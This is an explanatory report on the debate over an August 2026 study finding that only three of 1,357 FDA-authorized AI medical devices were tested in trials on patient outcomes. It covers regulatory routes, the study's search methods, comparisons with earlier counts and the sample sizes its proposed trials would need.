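# Responses to the August 2026 finding that three of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI medical devices were tested on patient outcomes

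## What FDA authorization of an AI device does and does not show

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in *PLOS Digital Health* on 19 August 2026, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for public evidence that AI medical devices help patients. Of the 1,357 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by 5 December 2025, they linked 34 to registered trials and found three that anyone had tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or return to hospital. The finding drew responses because FDA authorization influences decisions well beyond the agency. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that insurers cover cleared devices whatever the evidence on outcomes, that investors value startups by their clearances, and that companies use US clearance to help them enter markets abroad.

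How alarming the number is depends on what an authorization is supposed to establish. Legally, it allows a company to sell a particular device for a particular use. The FDA says listed devices have passed "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness," as quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. The evidence a company must submit varies greatly with the device's risk class and route to market.

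### Risk classes and the three routes

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices carry low risk and need only "general controls," the baseline rules for all devices. Class II devices carry moderate risk, so the FDA adds "special controls," requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices could do serious harm. Most AI devices are in Class II, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review of the public documents behind 691 AI devices.

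A new type of device, meaning one that was not on sale before 28 May 1976, automatically begins in Class III, however harmless it may be, and stays there until the FDA moves it. A Class III device needs premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, for which the company must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. This is expensive and often requires trials, so most companies look for one of the two ways out of Class III.

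De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no legal predecessor. The FDA reviews the device on its own evidence, places it in Class I or II and, for Class II, writes the special controls. For 510(k) clearance, the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate device, one already legally on sale. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, quotes the agency's test. The two devices must share an intended use, and any differences in technology must "not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness."

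In September 2022, Caption Health asked the FDA for De Novo classification of software that uses heart images to estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The FDA granted the request in February 2023 and wrote the new device type into its regulations in June 2026, in an order published as Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). Caption's software can now serve as a predicate, so a competitor with an equivalent product can file a 510(k) instead of repeating the De Novo process. The order describes the 510(k) route as less burdensome.

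The special controls in that order indicate what the FDA wants to know about such a product. The maker must test the software on images it did not use in development, with enough cases from important groups of patients to estimate performance in each. It must report objective measures, such as sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the software catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly passes). The label must give the results with confidence intervals and describe the situations in which the software may fail. These requirements are serious, but none of them obliges the maker to track what happens to patients. The main danger the FDA identified was an inaccurate output that leads to poor diagnosis or treatment. Testing accuracy is the natural way to address that danger, but it does not show whether an accurate output benefits patients.

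The FDA can also move a device type to a lower class after it has been on the market for years. *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (FDA, 2020) moved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays from Class III to Class II. Makers of these products have since been able to use the 510(k) route.

### How a chain of predicates works

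The following chain is invented, but each step is ordinary. In 2009 a company sells Program A, which contains no AI. A radiologist uses it to measure a lung nodule (a small spot that may or may not be cancer) by drawing around the nodule on a CT scan. The FDA cleared Program A as equivalent to the digital calipers on an older viewing workstation.

In 2017 another company develops Program B, which uses machine learning to draw the outline. The intended use is still measurement, so the company names A as its predicate and shows, on 200 stored scans, that B's outlines agree with radiologists' outlines. Program C follows in 2021, with B as its predicate. It has a new neural network and calculates how much a nodule has grown since the last scan. Its maker checks this calculation on 300 stored scans. In 2025 the FDA clears Program D, with C as its predicate. D is faster and accepts images from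 more makes of scanner, and the evidence again comes from stored scans.

D's clearance establishes that D measures nodules about as well as C does. The companies broke no rules and skipped no required tests, but no one has enrolled a patient or compared D with A, or with a radiologist who has no software. No company in the chain had to show whether measuring nodules with software gets people the right treatment sooner or helps them live longer. The equivalence test does set a limit. If the maker of C had claimed that its program diagnoses cancer, the intended use would have changed and B would no longer have served as a predicate.

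Lin and colleagues worry that small risks can accumulate over generations of devices in this way, and they cite an earlier finding that a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues raise the same concern about gaps in evidence. Both arguments are about the design of the 510(k) route, and neither group traced a particular injury back through a chain of predicates.

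FDA reviewers do catch weak testing in 510(k) submissions, though the tests they review measure performance rather than patient outcomes. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai, an Australian company that wanted to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, according to the agency's letter, the FDA had over several years put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. Each hold was partly due to problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the companies had already won authorization for a similar product.

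### The comparison with drugs

By contrast, a company seeking to sell a new drug under the FDA's New Drug Application route must first supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from clinical trials. These are typically large Phase III trials in which researchers assign the drug to patients at random and choose the main measure of success in advance. A company cannot win approval by showing that its drug resembles an older one, unless it is a generic, which must contain the same active ingredient.

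Much of the debate contrasts AI devices with drugs and implants, and the contrast is easy to overstate. The FDA approves many drugs on surrogate endpoints, measures that stand in for patient benefit, such as lower blood pressure or a shrinking tumor, and some implants have reached the market through 510(k). Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that drugs and implantable devices cannot enter use "without proof of clinical impact." Still, the maker of a new drug has to test it on people before selling it, while the maker of a typical AI device does not have to run a prospective trial, one planned in advance that follows patients forward in time. The 510(k) rules are the same for devices without AI, and the study did not compare AI devices with them, so it cannot show that AI devices are less well tested.

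### Accuracy, process and patient outcomes

The count of three depends on separating patient-centered outcomes from measures of accuracy and process. Accuracy measures, such as sensitivity and specificity, describe how often a device's output is right. Process measures describe how care runs, such as how fast a report is ready or how long patients stay in hospital. A patient-centered outcome is something that patients feel or that affects their survival, such as death, a stroke, the ability to return to work or quality of life. Abulibdeh and colleagues also counted readmission to hospital as a patient-centered outcome when it was a trial's main endpoint, and treated accuracy as a surrogate.

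Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Of 1,000 patients scanned, 50 have a clot. Radiologists find 40 of them working alone and 48 with the software, so sensitivity rises from 80% to 96%, a large gain in accuracy. The software also moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue, and the average report arrives half an hour earlier, which is a gain in process. But the doctors judge all eight additional clots too small to treat and send those patients home with the same prescriptions they would have had anyway. If the faster reports change no treatment either, nobody lives longer or avoids a second admission. Some patients may be slightly worse off because they had a worrying result and another scan.

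If the eight clots had been large and dangerous, the same rise in sensitivity might have saved lives, but the accuracy figures would have been identical. Telling the two cases apart requires recording what the doctors did next and what happened to the patients.

Public FDA documents seldom report an AI device's accuracy or patient outcomes. Of the 691 device summaries that Lin and colleagues read, 166 gave a figure for sensitivity, 152 gave one for specificity, and three reported any patient outcome. The match with the August count of three is a coincidence, as Lin and colleagues used different documents and an earlier cutoff. The agency sees more than it publishes, and Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that a lack of published evidence does not by itself mean poor oversight, but they object that doctors, hospitals and patients have no way to check.

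### How many devices there are

Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154 and neurology with 76. About 96% of the entries (1,553) came through 510(k), which means they reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. Another 40 came through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

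The number of authorizations has grown steeply. IntuitionLabs sorted the September list by decision date and found 42 authorizations in all the years up to 2015, 335 in 2025, and 181 in the first half of 2026.

Sources give slightly different totals for authorized AI devices. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* gives 1,430 to the end of 2025, while Abulibdeh and colleagues had 1,357 up to early December. The FDA adds some decisions to its list months late. It also compiles the list largely by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so a device whose summary lacks those terms can be left off. The FDA has warned in bulletins that the list is not exhaustive. These gaps make little difference to a proportion as small as three in 1,357.

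The devices in the review by Lin and colleagues have less in common than the phrase "AI device" suggests. They include programs that read scans, whole PET/CT scanners with some AI features, and a laboratory system that tests bacteria against antibiotics. One recall listed in the review concerned lubricating grease that left marks on head scans.

### Who responded, and to what

Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require registered prospective trials before it clears Class II and III AI devices, hospitals to vet tools and track them over time, and Medicare and private insurers to pay for demonstrated benefit. Clinicians, researchers, companies and regulators took positions on all of these proposals in the following months, but only some of them were responding to the study.

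A direct response names the study or plainly refers to it. The early ones came from the trade and medical press. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reported the finding to health technology readers on 8 September. Two days later, Shroff (2026) summarized it for physicians in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* and concluded that authorization and clinical validation "answer different questions."

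On 18 August, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper overlaps with the study because it covers testing before sale and monitoring afterward, but it came out a day before the study, so it is not a response to it. Mesko found no authorized device that uses generative AI as of September. Companies and provider groups that commented on the paper were answering the FDA's questions, so their letters count as direct responses to the study only where they mention it.

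Two later FDA actions were not necessarily responses to the study either. On 17 September the FDA kept its premarket clearance requirement for radiology AI, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Keeps Radiology AI Revenue Tied to Premarket Clearance* (2026), but the agency had already turned down Harrison.ai's petition in April, more than four months before the study appeared. On 2 October Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that AI was among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, but the FDA draws up such priorities every year.

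## How the study counted three, and what the count misses

The count of three came from a search of public records, so its accuracy depends on how complete that search was. Abulibdeh and colleagues call their work a "regulatory evidence census." They took a list of authorized devices, looked for trials of each one, and sorted the trials by what they were designed to measure. They did not pool the trials' results or grade their quality. The search very probably missed some outcome trials, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the overall finding that few of the devices were tested on patient outcomes.

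### From 1,357 devices to three

The study combined the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices with a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology, then removed duplicates by comparing manufacturers, device names and FDA submission numbers. Its stated cutoff is 5 December 2025, which seems to be the day the FDA released that version of its list, not the date of the last decision on it. TrustThink's *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* (2025) gives the same release date. In an early 2026 copy of the FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the newest decision dates from 29 September 2025. Devices authorized that autumn are therefore probably missing from the study, which would explain much of the gap between its total of 1,357 and the trade press's total of 1,430 for the end of 2025.

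Each entry is an authorization, and one product can have several. Philips's EPIQ ultrasound series appears nine times between April 2024 and July 2025. Aidoc's radiology program BriefCase-Triage appears five times in less than a year. If the study's total includes such repeats, as its size suggests, it covers fewer than 1,357 different products.

The researchers first used a program to search PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for the names of each device and its maker alongside words such as "mortality," "readmission" and "complications." They then used software to collect the trial numbers assigned by ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public register of trials, from the 510(k) summaries on the FDA's website, and searched PubMed for papers with those numbers. Finally, reviewers read the registry records by hand and noted each trial's design, size, sponsor, endpoints and exclusions.

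To be included, a trial had to be registered in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov and linked to a device on the list, but its results did not have to be published. Thirty-four devices, or 2.5% of the total, had trials that qualified. Twelve of the 34 had results posted on the register, and 12 had results published in a peer-reviewed paper.

The researchers then classified each trial by its primary endpoint, the result that the organizers name in advance as the test of success. Twenty-eight trials used a surrogate such as diagnostic accuracy, three used a process measure such as efficiency, and three used a patient-centered outcome. A trial whose primary endpoint was sensitivity counted as a surrogate trial even if it also recorded deaths as a secondary result. This rule is reasonable because organizers choose the number of patients to suit the primary endpoint, and a secondary result from a trial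 of 200 people may be little more than chance. But it means the count of three includes only trials designed around patient outcomes, not every trial that recorded them.

Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the study's authors, said in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*: "We expected the evidence base to be thin. We did not expect three." The article does not name the three devices, so readers have to look for them in a supplementary spreadsheet of trials. It describes the three studies only as having "modest sample sizes and limited geographic diversity," and does not report whether patients did better with the device. The count includes devices because they were tested on patient outcomes, so any of the three may have failed its test.

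### What the 34 trials looked like

Apart from anesthesiology, which had none, trials were scarcest in radiology, the specialty with by far the most devices.

| Specialty | Devices with a linked trial | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 13 of 88 | 14.8% |
| Neurology | 6 of 62 | 9.7% |
| Cardiovascular | 12 of 126 | 9.5% |
| Radiology | 3 of 1,059 | 0.3% |
| Anesthesiology | 0 of 22 | 0% |

The paper advises caution about these differences because the numbers are small. Three more radiology trials would double radiology's share but still leave it below 1%.

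Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Nine trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, 16 enrolled between 100 and 500, and nine enrolled more than 500. Twenty tested software for diagnosis, seven for screening, and only three for guiding treatment. The trials' purposes and sizes partly explain their endpoints, since accuracy is the obvious measure of a diagnostic tool and a trial of a few hundred people is usually too small to detect a difference in deaths.

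Nine trials reported results for any subgroup of patients. Five reported them by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity, and none by language. Nearly all the trials excluded children, and many left out people who did not speak English or who had a mental impairment.

Some of the exclusion percentages are less reliable than they sound because they come from few trials. Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that a third of radiology trials and 42% of cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women. Those figures represent one of three radiology trials and five of 12 cardiovascular trials.

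The article also calls all 34 trials prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective, meaning they used existing data. Researchers can register a study before they begin it even if it uses old scans from patients whose care is long over. The other 30 trials followed patients forward in time and covered 2.2% of the devices.

### Why the search would miss trials

Much of the search depended on trial numbers in 510(k) summaries, which date from the time of clearance. If the FDA cleared a stroke program in 2021 and hospitals registered a trial of it in 2023, the 2021 summary could not include the trial's number. Only the PubMed search could find that trial, and only if a published paper mentioned the product or its maker in a place the search covered.

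This weakness is especially serious in a count of outcome trials. A company can test accuracy on stored scans before it applies for clearance. A trial that measures deaths or readmissions is more likely to come later, because it needs many patients and a device that hospitals are using in ordinary care. The paper's list of limitations does not include this problem.

They do acknowledge other gaps. They could not open every 510(k) summary in full, did not search systematically for published but unregistered studies, and could not see tests that companies kept private. The FDA warns that its public summaries leave out most of what a company may submit. The article also describes collecting trial numbers only from 510(k) summaries. Devices that came through De Novo or premarket approval have a different kind of summary, and their makers are more likely to have run a trial.

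The search probably missed some trials run outside the United States, because it started from American regulatory documents and an American register. Of the 34 trials, 23 took place only in the United States, ten were international and one had no clear location. None took place in a single country outside the United States. Many of the companies on the FDA's list are based in China, South Korea, Israel or Europe, and it would be odd if none had run a registered trial solely at home.

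A device without a linked trial may still have been tested in one. The authors write that 97.5% of cleared devices enter use "without a single registered prospective trial," but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that they could not link a registered trial to those devices.

### A trial that the count probably missed

HeartFlow sells software that uses a CT scan of the heart to estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow, a measure doctors call FFR-CT. The software is on the FDA's AI list more than once. Hardian Health's *FDA-listed AI/ML-enabled medical devices* includes HeartFlow FFRct Analysis, and the FDA cleared a version named HeartFlow Analysis in July 2025.

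HeartFlow also sponsored a randomized trial, PRECISE, according to the registry record in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The PRECISE Protocol*. *Comparison of an Initial Risk-Based Testing Strategy vs Usual Testing* (Douglas, Nanna and colleagues, 2023) reported the results for 2,103 patients at 65 sites in North America and Europe. All had stable symptoms, mostly chest pain, that suggested coronary artery disease. Half received the usual tests, such as a stress test. In the other half, patients at minimal risk had no test at first, and the rest had a CT scan, followed by FFR-CT if the scan showed a narrowing of 30% to 90%.

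The primary endpoint combined three events within a year: death, a nonfatal heart attack, and a catheterization that found no serious blockage. Catheterization involves threading a tube into the heart's arteries, so doctors want to avoid doing it unnecessarily. Death and heart attack are clearly patient-centered outcomes.

PRECISE is almost certainly not one of the three, because it enrolled 2,103 patients on two continents, and the three are described as having modest samples and limited geography. Either the search missed it or the researchers put it in another category because its endpoint was mixed. The search could easily have missed it even though it is on ClinicalTrials.gov, since the software was already on the market when the trial began enrolling in 2018, and the paper's title and abstract mention neither HeartFlow nor its product.

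Whether it belongs in the count is debatable. The combined endpoint occurred in 4.2% of patients in the new strategy and 11.3% of those who had usual testing. Almost all of the difference came from unnecessary catheterizations, with 27 under the new strategy and 107 under usual testing. Five patients died under the new strategy and seven under usual testing. Nonfatal heart attacks were more common under the new strategy, at 13 versus five. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Douglas and colleagues called for more trials to confirm that the strategy is safe.

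PRECISE also tested a whole plan of care. Fewer than a third of the patients in the new strategy got a usable FFR-CT result, and some of the benefit may have come from the CT scans or from leaving low-risk patients alone. Counting the trial would raise the number of AI devices with outcome evidence, but the trial does not show that the software saves lives. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite another candidate in their introduction, a Swedish randomized trial of AI-supported mammography.

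### How much missed trials would matter

If the search missed ten devices with outcome trials, the true count would be 13 of 1,357, or 1.0%. If it missed thirty, the count would be 33, or 2.4%. For the share to reach one in ten, the search would have to have missed 133 devices, which is hard to believe because outcome trials are expensive and companies have every reason to advertise them. A few missed trials would change the exact figure of three, but not the conclusion that very few authorized AI devices have been through an outcome trial.

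The denominator is as doubtful as the count. Merging repeated authorizations of the same product would shrink it. If the 1,357 entries hypothetically represented 1,000 products, 33 tested products would be 3.3% of them. The entries also differ in how much they need an outcome trial. Nobody would expect a separate survival trial for an AI feature that makes an MRI scan faster, but the need is greater for a program that decides which patients get treatment.

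Abulibdeh and colleagues could not separate these cases because they did not classify all the devices by risk, by how independently the AI works, or by how closely a doctor supervises it. The share of treatment-guiding software with outcome evidence would be more informative, but their data are not enough to calculate it or to compare these devices with ones that contain no AI.

*Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Borfitz, 2026) reports that MIT Critical Data, the international consortium behind the study, is now tracing the predicates of authorized AI devices back as far as they go to learn what those earlier devices contributed. Rodrigo Gameiro, a member of the consortium, said one recent authorization led back to a product that was already on sale when the modern device rules took effect in 1976 and had been allowed to stay on the market. He said the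 group does not know when anyone last thoroughly assessed the evidence for that product.

### Earlier counts

Other researchers have reported much higher figures for clinical evidence, which can seem to contradict the August study. The figures differ most on published research. Abulibdeh and colleagues report peer-reviewed publications for 12 of 1,357 devices, while Lin and colleagues found them for 272 of 691, or 39.4%.

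The two groups counted different things. Lin and colleagues searched two databases of medical papers for each device's name, its maker and any institution involved, with up to three attempts per device, and accepted any paper that analyzed how the device performed. The 12 in the August study are devices with a registered trial that led to a paper. Read literally, the statement that only 12 devices "had peer-reviewed publications" is wrong by a wide margin. However, more than half of the 272 devices had only one or two papers, and a paper on a device's accuracy doesn't show that the device improves patients' health.

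The figures for prospective research differ for a similar reason. Lin and colleagues found prospective data in the FDA summaries of 53 of 691 devices, in a set ending in July 2023. The August study covered about twice as many devices but counted 30 with prospective trials. A company can collect data from new patients without registering the study, or register it and leave the registration number out of the summary. The August search would probably have missed the study in either case. Lin and colleagues also found randomized trials in the summaries of six devices, or 0.9% of the 691. Their abstract gives 1.6% because it counts only the 368 devices whose summaries described a study design.

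Lin and colleagues' matching count of three devices with patient outcomes does little to support the August figure. Their count also omits trials run after clearance, and it used a looser definition of patient outcomes that included vital signs.

George Siontis, a cardiologist at the University of Bern, and colleagues examined 903 devices and found that clinical performance studies were available for 505 of them, or 55.9%, at the time of clearance (RAPS, 2025). Such a study checks a device's output on patients' data, for instance by comparing its reading of a scan with an expert's. A device can pass and count toward the 55.9% even if nobody has followed a patient to see what happened next.

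A group at the University of North Carolina published a still earlier analysis as a commentary in *Nature Medicine* in August 2024, which AuntMinnie covered in *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation, study finds*. Of 521 authorizations, the group classed 148 as prospectively validated and 22 as validated in randomized trials, according to Ten News' *Nearly 50 pc of FDA-approved AI medical devices not trained on real*. The group found no published validation data for 226. The researchers examined how companies tested the devices, although the Ten News headline mistakenly refers to how they were trained.

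| Source of the figures | Devices | Evidence counted | Devices that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Registered trial with a patient-centered primary endpoint | 3 (0.2%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Any linked registered trial | 34 (2.5%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Patient outcomes in the FDA summary | 3 (0.4%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Any peer-reviewed paper on performance | 272 (39.4%) |
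| Ten News | 521 | Prospective validation | 148 (28.4%) |
| RAPS | 903 | Clinical performance study at clearance | 505 (55.9%) |

The counts suggest that makers often test whether a device gives the right answer, less often test it on new patients, and very rarely test whether patients benefit.

### The failures cited in the debate

A shortage of trials does not show that any device has failed, so people who want stricter rules also point to software that did fail. Two examples, Epic's sepsis model and IBM's Watson for Oncology, recur in the August study and the responses to it. Both performed badly, but neither had FDA clearance when researchers exposed the problems.

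Epic, an electronic health records company, makes a model that uses a patient's record to estimate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It alerts staff when the risk is high. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 28,000 patients and published the results in 2021. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, yet alerted staff about 18% of all hospitalized patients. It scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

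Abulibdeh and colleagues cite these results as an example of how algorithms can falter in practice, but they don't say that the FDA had cleared the model. *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's direct response to the study, says, "Epic's tool is FDA-cleared and in your hospital already." The tool may be in many readers' hospitals, but the claim that it is FDA-cleared is a mistake. The FDA first authorized an AI sepsis tool on 2 April 2024, when it granted Prenosis's De Novo request for Sepsis ImmunoScore. By then the Michigan results were almost three years old, and hospitals had been using Epic's model and similar tools without FDA review. The FDA's list includes no sepsis tool from Epic among its decisions between that authorization and September 2025.

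The August study itself makes an error about Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments based on a patient's records. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that hospitals abroad adopted it "after FDA clearance," and later that it was "initially cleared in the U.S." There is no record of such a clearance. IBM sold Watson as an advisory tool for doctors and did not take it through FDA review. The two works that the study cites for the example are about how often Watson's advice matched what doctors chose (concordance). It matched in 33% of cases in Denmark and in 12% of gastric cancer cases in China.

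These figures are two low results from different countries, and only one is for a particular cancer, though Ashoo describes them as agreement of 12% to 33% "depending on the cancer type." Disagreement with local doctors could reflect bad advice, different national guidelines or drugs that a hospital does not stock. Agreement rates also do not measure whether patients lived longer.

Neither product went through FDA review, although both are cited in arguments for reform as warnings about what FDA clearance lets through. A rule requiring trials before clearance would not have applied to either product unless the FDA had first decided to regulate it. The Michigan study was also a test of accuracy, which was enough to expose the sepsis model's problems. That example supports checking software in the hospitals that use it more than it supports requiring large outcome trials.

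### Errors in the coverage

The most common mistake in accounts of the study concerns timing. AuntMinnie begins its report by saying that most AI medical tools were not tested on patient outcomes "prior to regulatory clearance." Abulibdeh and colleagues accepted registered trials from before or after clearance, up to their cutoff, and they claim that almost no device has been tested on outcomes at any time. That claim is stronger than the one AuntMinnie reported, and harder to support because so much of the search relied on documents written at clearance.

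AuntMinnie also wrote that 62% of the device studies used small and homogeneous groups of patients. In the study's abstract, 62% is the share that were observational, meaning that researchers tracked patients without assigning their care. The abstract mentions small groups later in the same sentence but gives no percentage for them.

HealthDay described the result in terms of devices "evaluated for clinical effectiveness," a phrase broad enough to include tests the study counted as surrogates. Borfitz wrote that the devices reached the market through 510(k), implying that all of them had, but further down quoted Gameiro's figure of more than 90%.

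Ashoo's article attributes the weaknesses of all 34 trials to the three devices "that underwent examination for clinical outcomes." It also reports that 82% of the devices used diagnostic accuracy as their main measure, but the 82% is a share of the 34 trials and includes other surrogate measures. Ashoo treats recalls as proof that devices caused enough harm to leave the market, although a company can recall a device to fix a software fault or add a missing warning to its label.

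Other accounts were more careful. Shroff told physicians that the shortage of outcome data shows only that the benefit of the remaining devices is often unproven, not that they are ineffective. The researchers repeated their caveat about the regulator to AuntMinnie, saying the absence of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep." They pointed to the reports the agency receives from manufacturers and to MAUDE, its database of medical device problems.

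They added that clinicians cannot read those sources, and their article also lists MAUDE among the FDA's "non-public" mechanisms. Manufacturers' full submissions are confidential, but anyone can search MAUDE. Lin and colleagues did so in November 2024 and found 489 adverse event reports involving 36 of the 691 devices they studied.

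## Calls for prospective trials with patient outcomes

Abulibdeh and colleagues found that few devices had been tested on patient outcomes, and they want companies to run the missing trials. Under their three-phase plan, a company could begin selling a device before finishing those trials.

In September, in a direct response to the finding, ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) explained the plan to cancer specialists and noted that software may classify a tumor better without changing treatment or extending survival. In another direct response that month, Ashoo told clinicians to ask vendors for prospective data and evidence that patients fared better.

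*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) appeared in the same journal on 6 October and does not cite the August study. Mirugwe wants regulators everywhere to refuse authorization until a company has tested its tool prospectively on diverse populations. This demand is more modest, because a company could meet it by measuring accuracy on new patients without recording whether any of them got better.

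### The three-phase proposal

| Phase | Timing | What the company must do | Minimum patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before clearance | Test the device on existing data from diverse, representative patients and report their demographics | None stated |
| 1 | Around clearance | Run a prospective study at one or more sites, in real clinical work, with safety and usability endpoints chosen in advance | 500 |
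| 2 | After clearance | Run a multi-center trial with patient-centered endpoints and subgroup analyses planned in advance | 2,000 |

Phase 0 would change the least. It would add a duty to report demographics for every device, but the FDA already expects performance tests, and its special controls for some device types require enough cases from important groups of patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues nonetheless say Phase 0 would remedy "the absence of any pre-clearance evidence standard."

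The timing of Phase 1 is vague. The article calls it "peri-clearance." AuntMinnie's summary puts the 500-patient study before clearance, but the researchers told the site it would happen "around clearance." A startup that had to finish the study before clearance could go an extra year or more without sales.

The researchers also want the FDA to require companies to register prospective trials of all Class II and III AI devices before clearance. They told AuntMinnie that this was the most immediate change the agency could make. Registering a trial is much easier than finishing one, and under the least strict interpretation of the proposal, a company would only have to publish its trial plan before selling the device.

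Phase 2 would produce the evidence on patient outcomes, but the article leaves much of it undefined. It compares Phase 2 with the large trials behind new drugs but doesn't say that researchers must assign patients or hospitals at random. It also doesn't say what happens to a device whose maker never finishes the trial, even though a company already selling its device has little to gain from a study that might show the device doesn't work.

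The endpoints also need a more precise definition. The article lists length of stay among the patient-centered outcomes for these later trials, but the August study classed it as a process measure unless it was tied to a clinical event. Ashoo's questions for vendors also mix patient outcomes with process measures. A hospital can shorten stays without making anyone healthier, so a company could satisfy a loosely written rule with a trial that the August study would not have counted.

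### Registration and reporting rules

Organizers register a trial by publishing its plan, including the primary endpoint and the number of patients they intend to recruit, before they enroll the first patient. This makes it harder to hide a bad result or switch to a more favorable endpoint afterward. Abulibdeh and colleagues want a public protocol and analysis plan for every evaluation of AI that affects patients.

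Registering a trial lets others see when its results are missing, but it does not make anyone release them. Most of the 34 registered trials had no posted results, though some may still have been running.

The researchers also want journals and funders to enforce two reporting standards. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, written before a trial begins, and CONSORT-AI covers the report of its results. CONSORT-AI builds on a general checklist for randomized trials that dates from 1996 and had 25 items in its 2010 version, according to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. CONSORT-AI adds software details, such as which version of the algorithm the trial used.

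Few researchers took up CONSORT-AI in its first years. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023. Of the 63 published from 2021 onward, 12 cited CONSORT-AI. Some of the others may have followed it without citing it.

Journals could raise that share by refusing papers that do not comply, but this would not affect companies that never submit one. The standards also let researchers choose the endpoint, so a trial that measures only accuracy in 80 patients can satisfy every item on the checklist. Enforcement would make trials easier to judge but would not necessarily produce more trials that measure patient outcomes.

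### Whether 500 and 2,000 patients are enough

The article gives no statistical calculation for either minimum. It supports the figure of 500 by noting that 73.5% of the 34 trials enrolled fewer patients, and it describes such trials as too small for comparing subgroups. This does not show that 500 is enough. For 2,000, the article cites the standard for new drugs, but drug companies calculate the size of each trial from the effect they expect.

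The right size depends on how common the outcome is and how much the device might change it. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. For a trial with two equal arms, the approximate number of patients in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

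where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who have the outcome without and with the device. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power.

If 10% of patients with a serious illness die under usual care and a device prevents one in five of those deaths, cutting the rate to 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 patients per arm. That is about 6,400 in total, more than three times the Phase 2 minimum. With 1,000 patients per arm, the trial could reliably detect only a fall to about 6.6% or lower. The device would have to prevent about a third of deaths, which few treatments do and which would be surprising for an alert.

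Phase 2 is also supposed to show whether benefits differ between patient groups, which is even harder. If a group makes up a fifth of the patients, a 2,000-patient trial has 200 of them in each arm. The death rate in that group would have to fall from 10% to about 3% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the change.

The minimum is more likely to be enough for outcomes that researchers measure on a scale, such as quality of life. About 400 patients per arm can detect a small average difference, equal to a fifth of a standard deviation. Applying the same minimum to every outcome is risky because a 2,000-patient trial that finds no significant difference in deaths may provide little evidence about the device, yet buyers could read it as proof that the device does nothing.

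Phase 1 measures safety and usability, so it does not need to detect a change in deaths. But the researchers justify its size partly by the need to see how a device performs in different groups, and 500 patients are too few for that. Suppose 50 of the 500 belong to a minority group, and ten of those 50 have the disease. If the software finds nine of the ten, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 100%. The software could be finding nearly every case in that group or missing almost half of them.

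Ten cases among 50 people is an optimistic assumption. In the hospital data behind one recent clearance of sepsis software, about 3% of visits involved sepsis. At that rate, 500 patients would include about 15 cases across all ages and races. If the software found 12 of 15, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 52% to 96%. Requiring a minimum number of cases would prevent such wide intervals better than requiring a minimum number of patients.

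### The Swedish mammography trial

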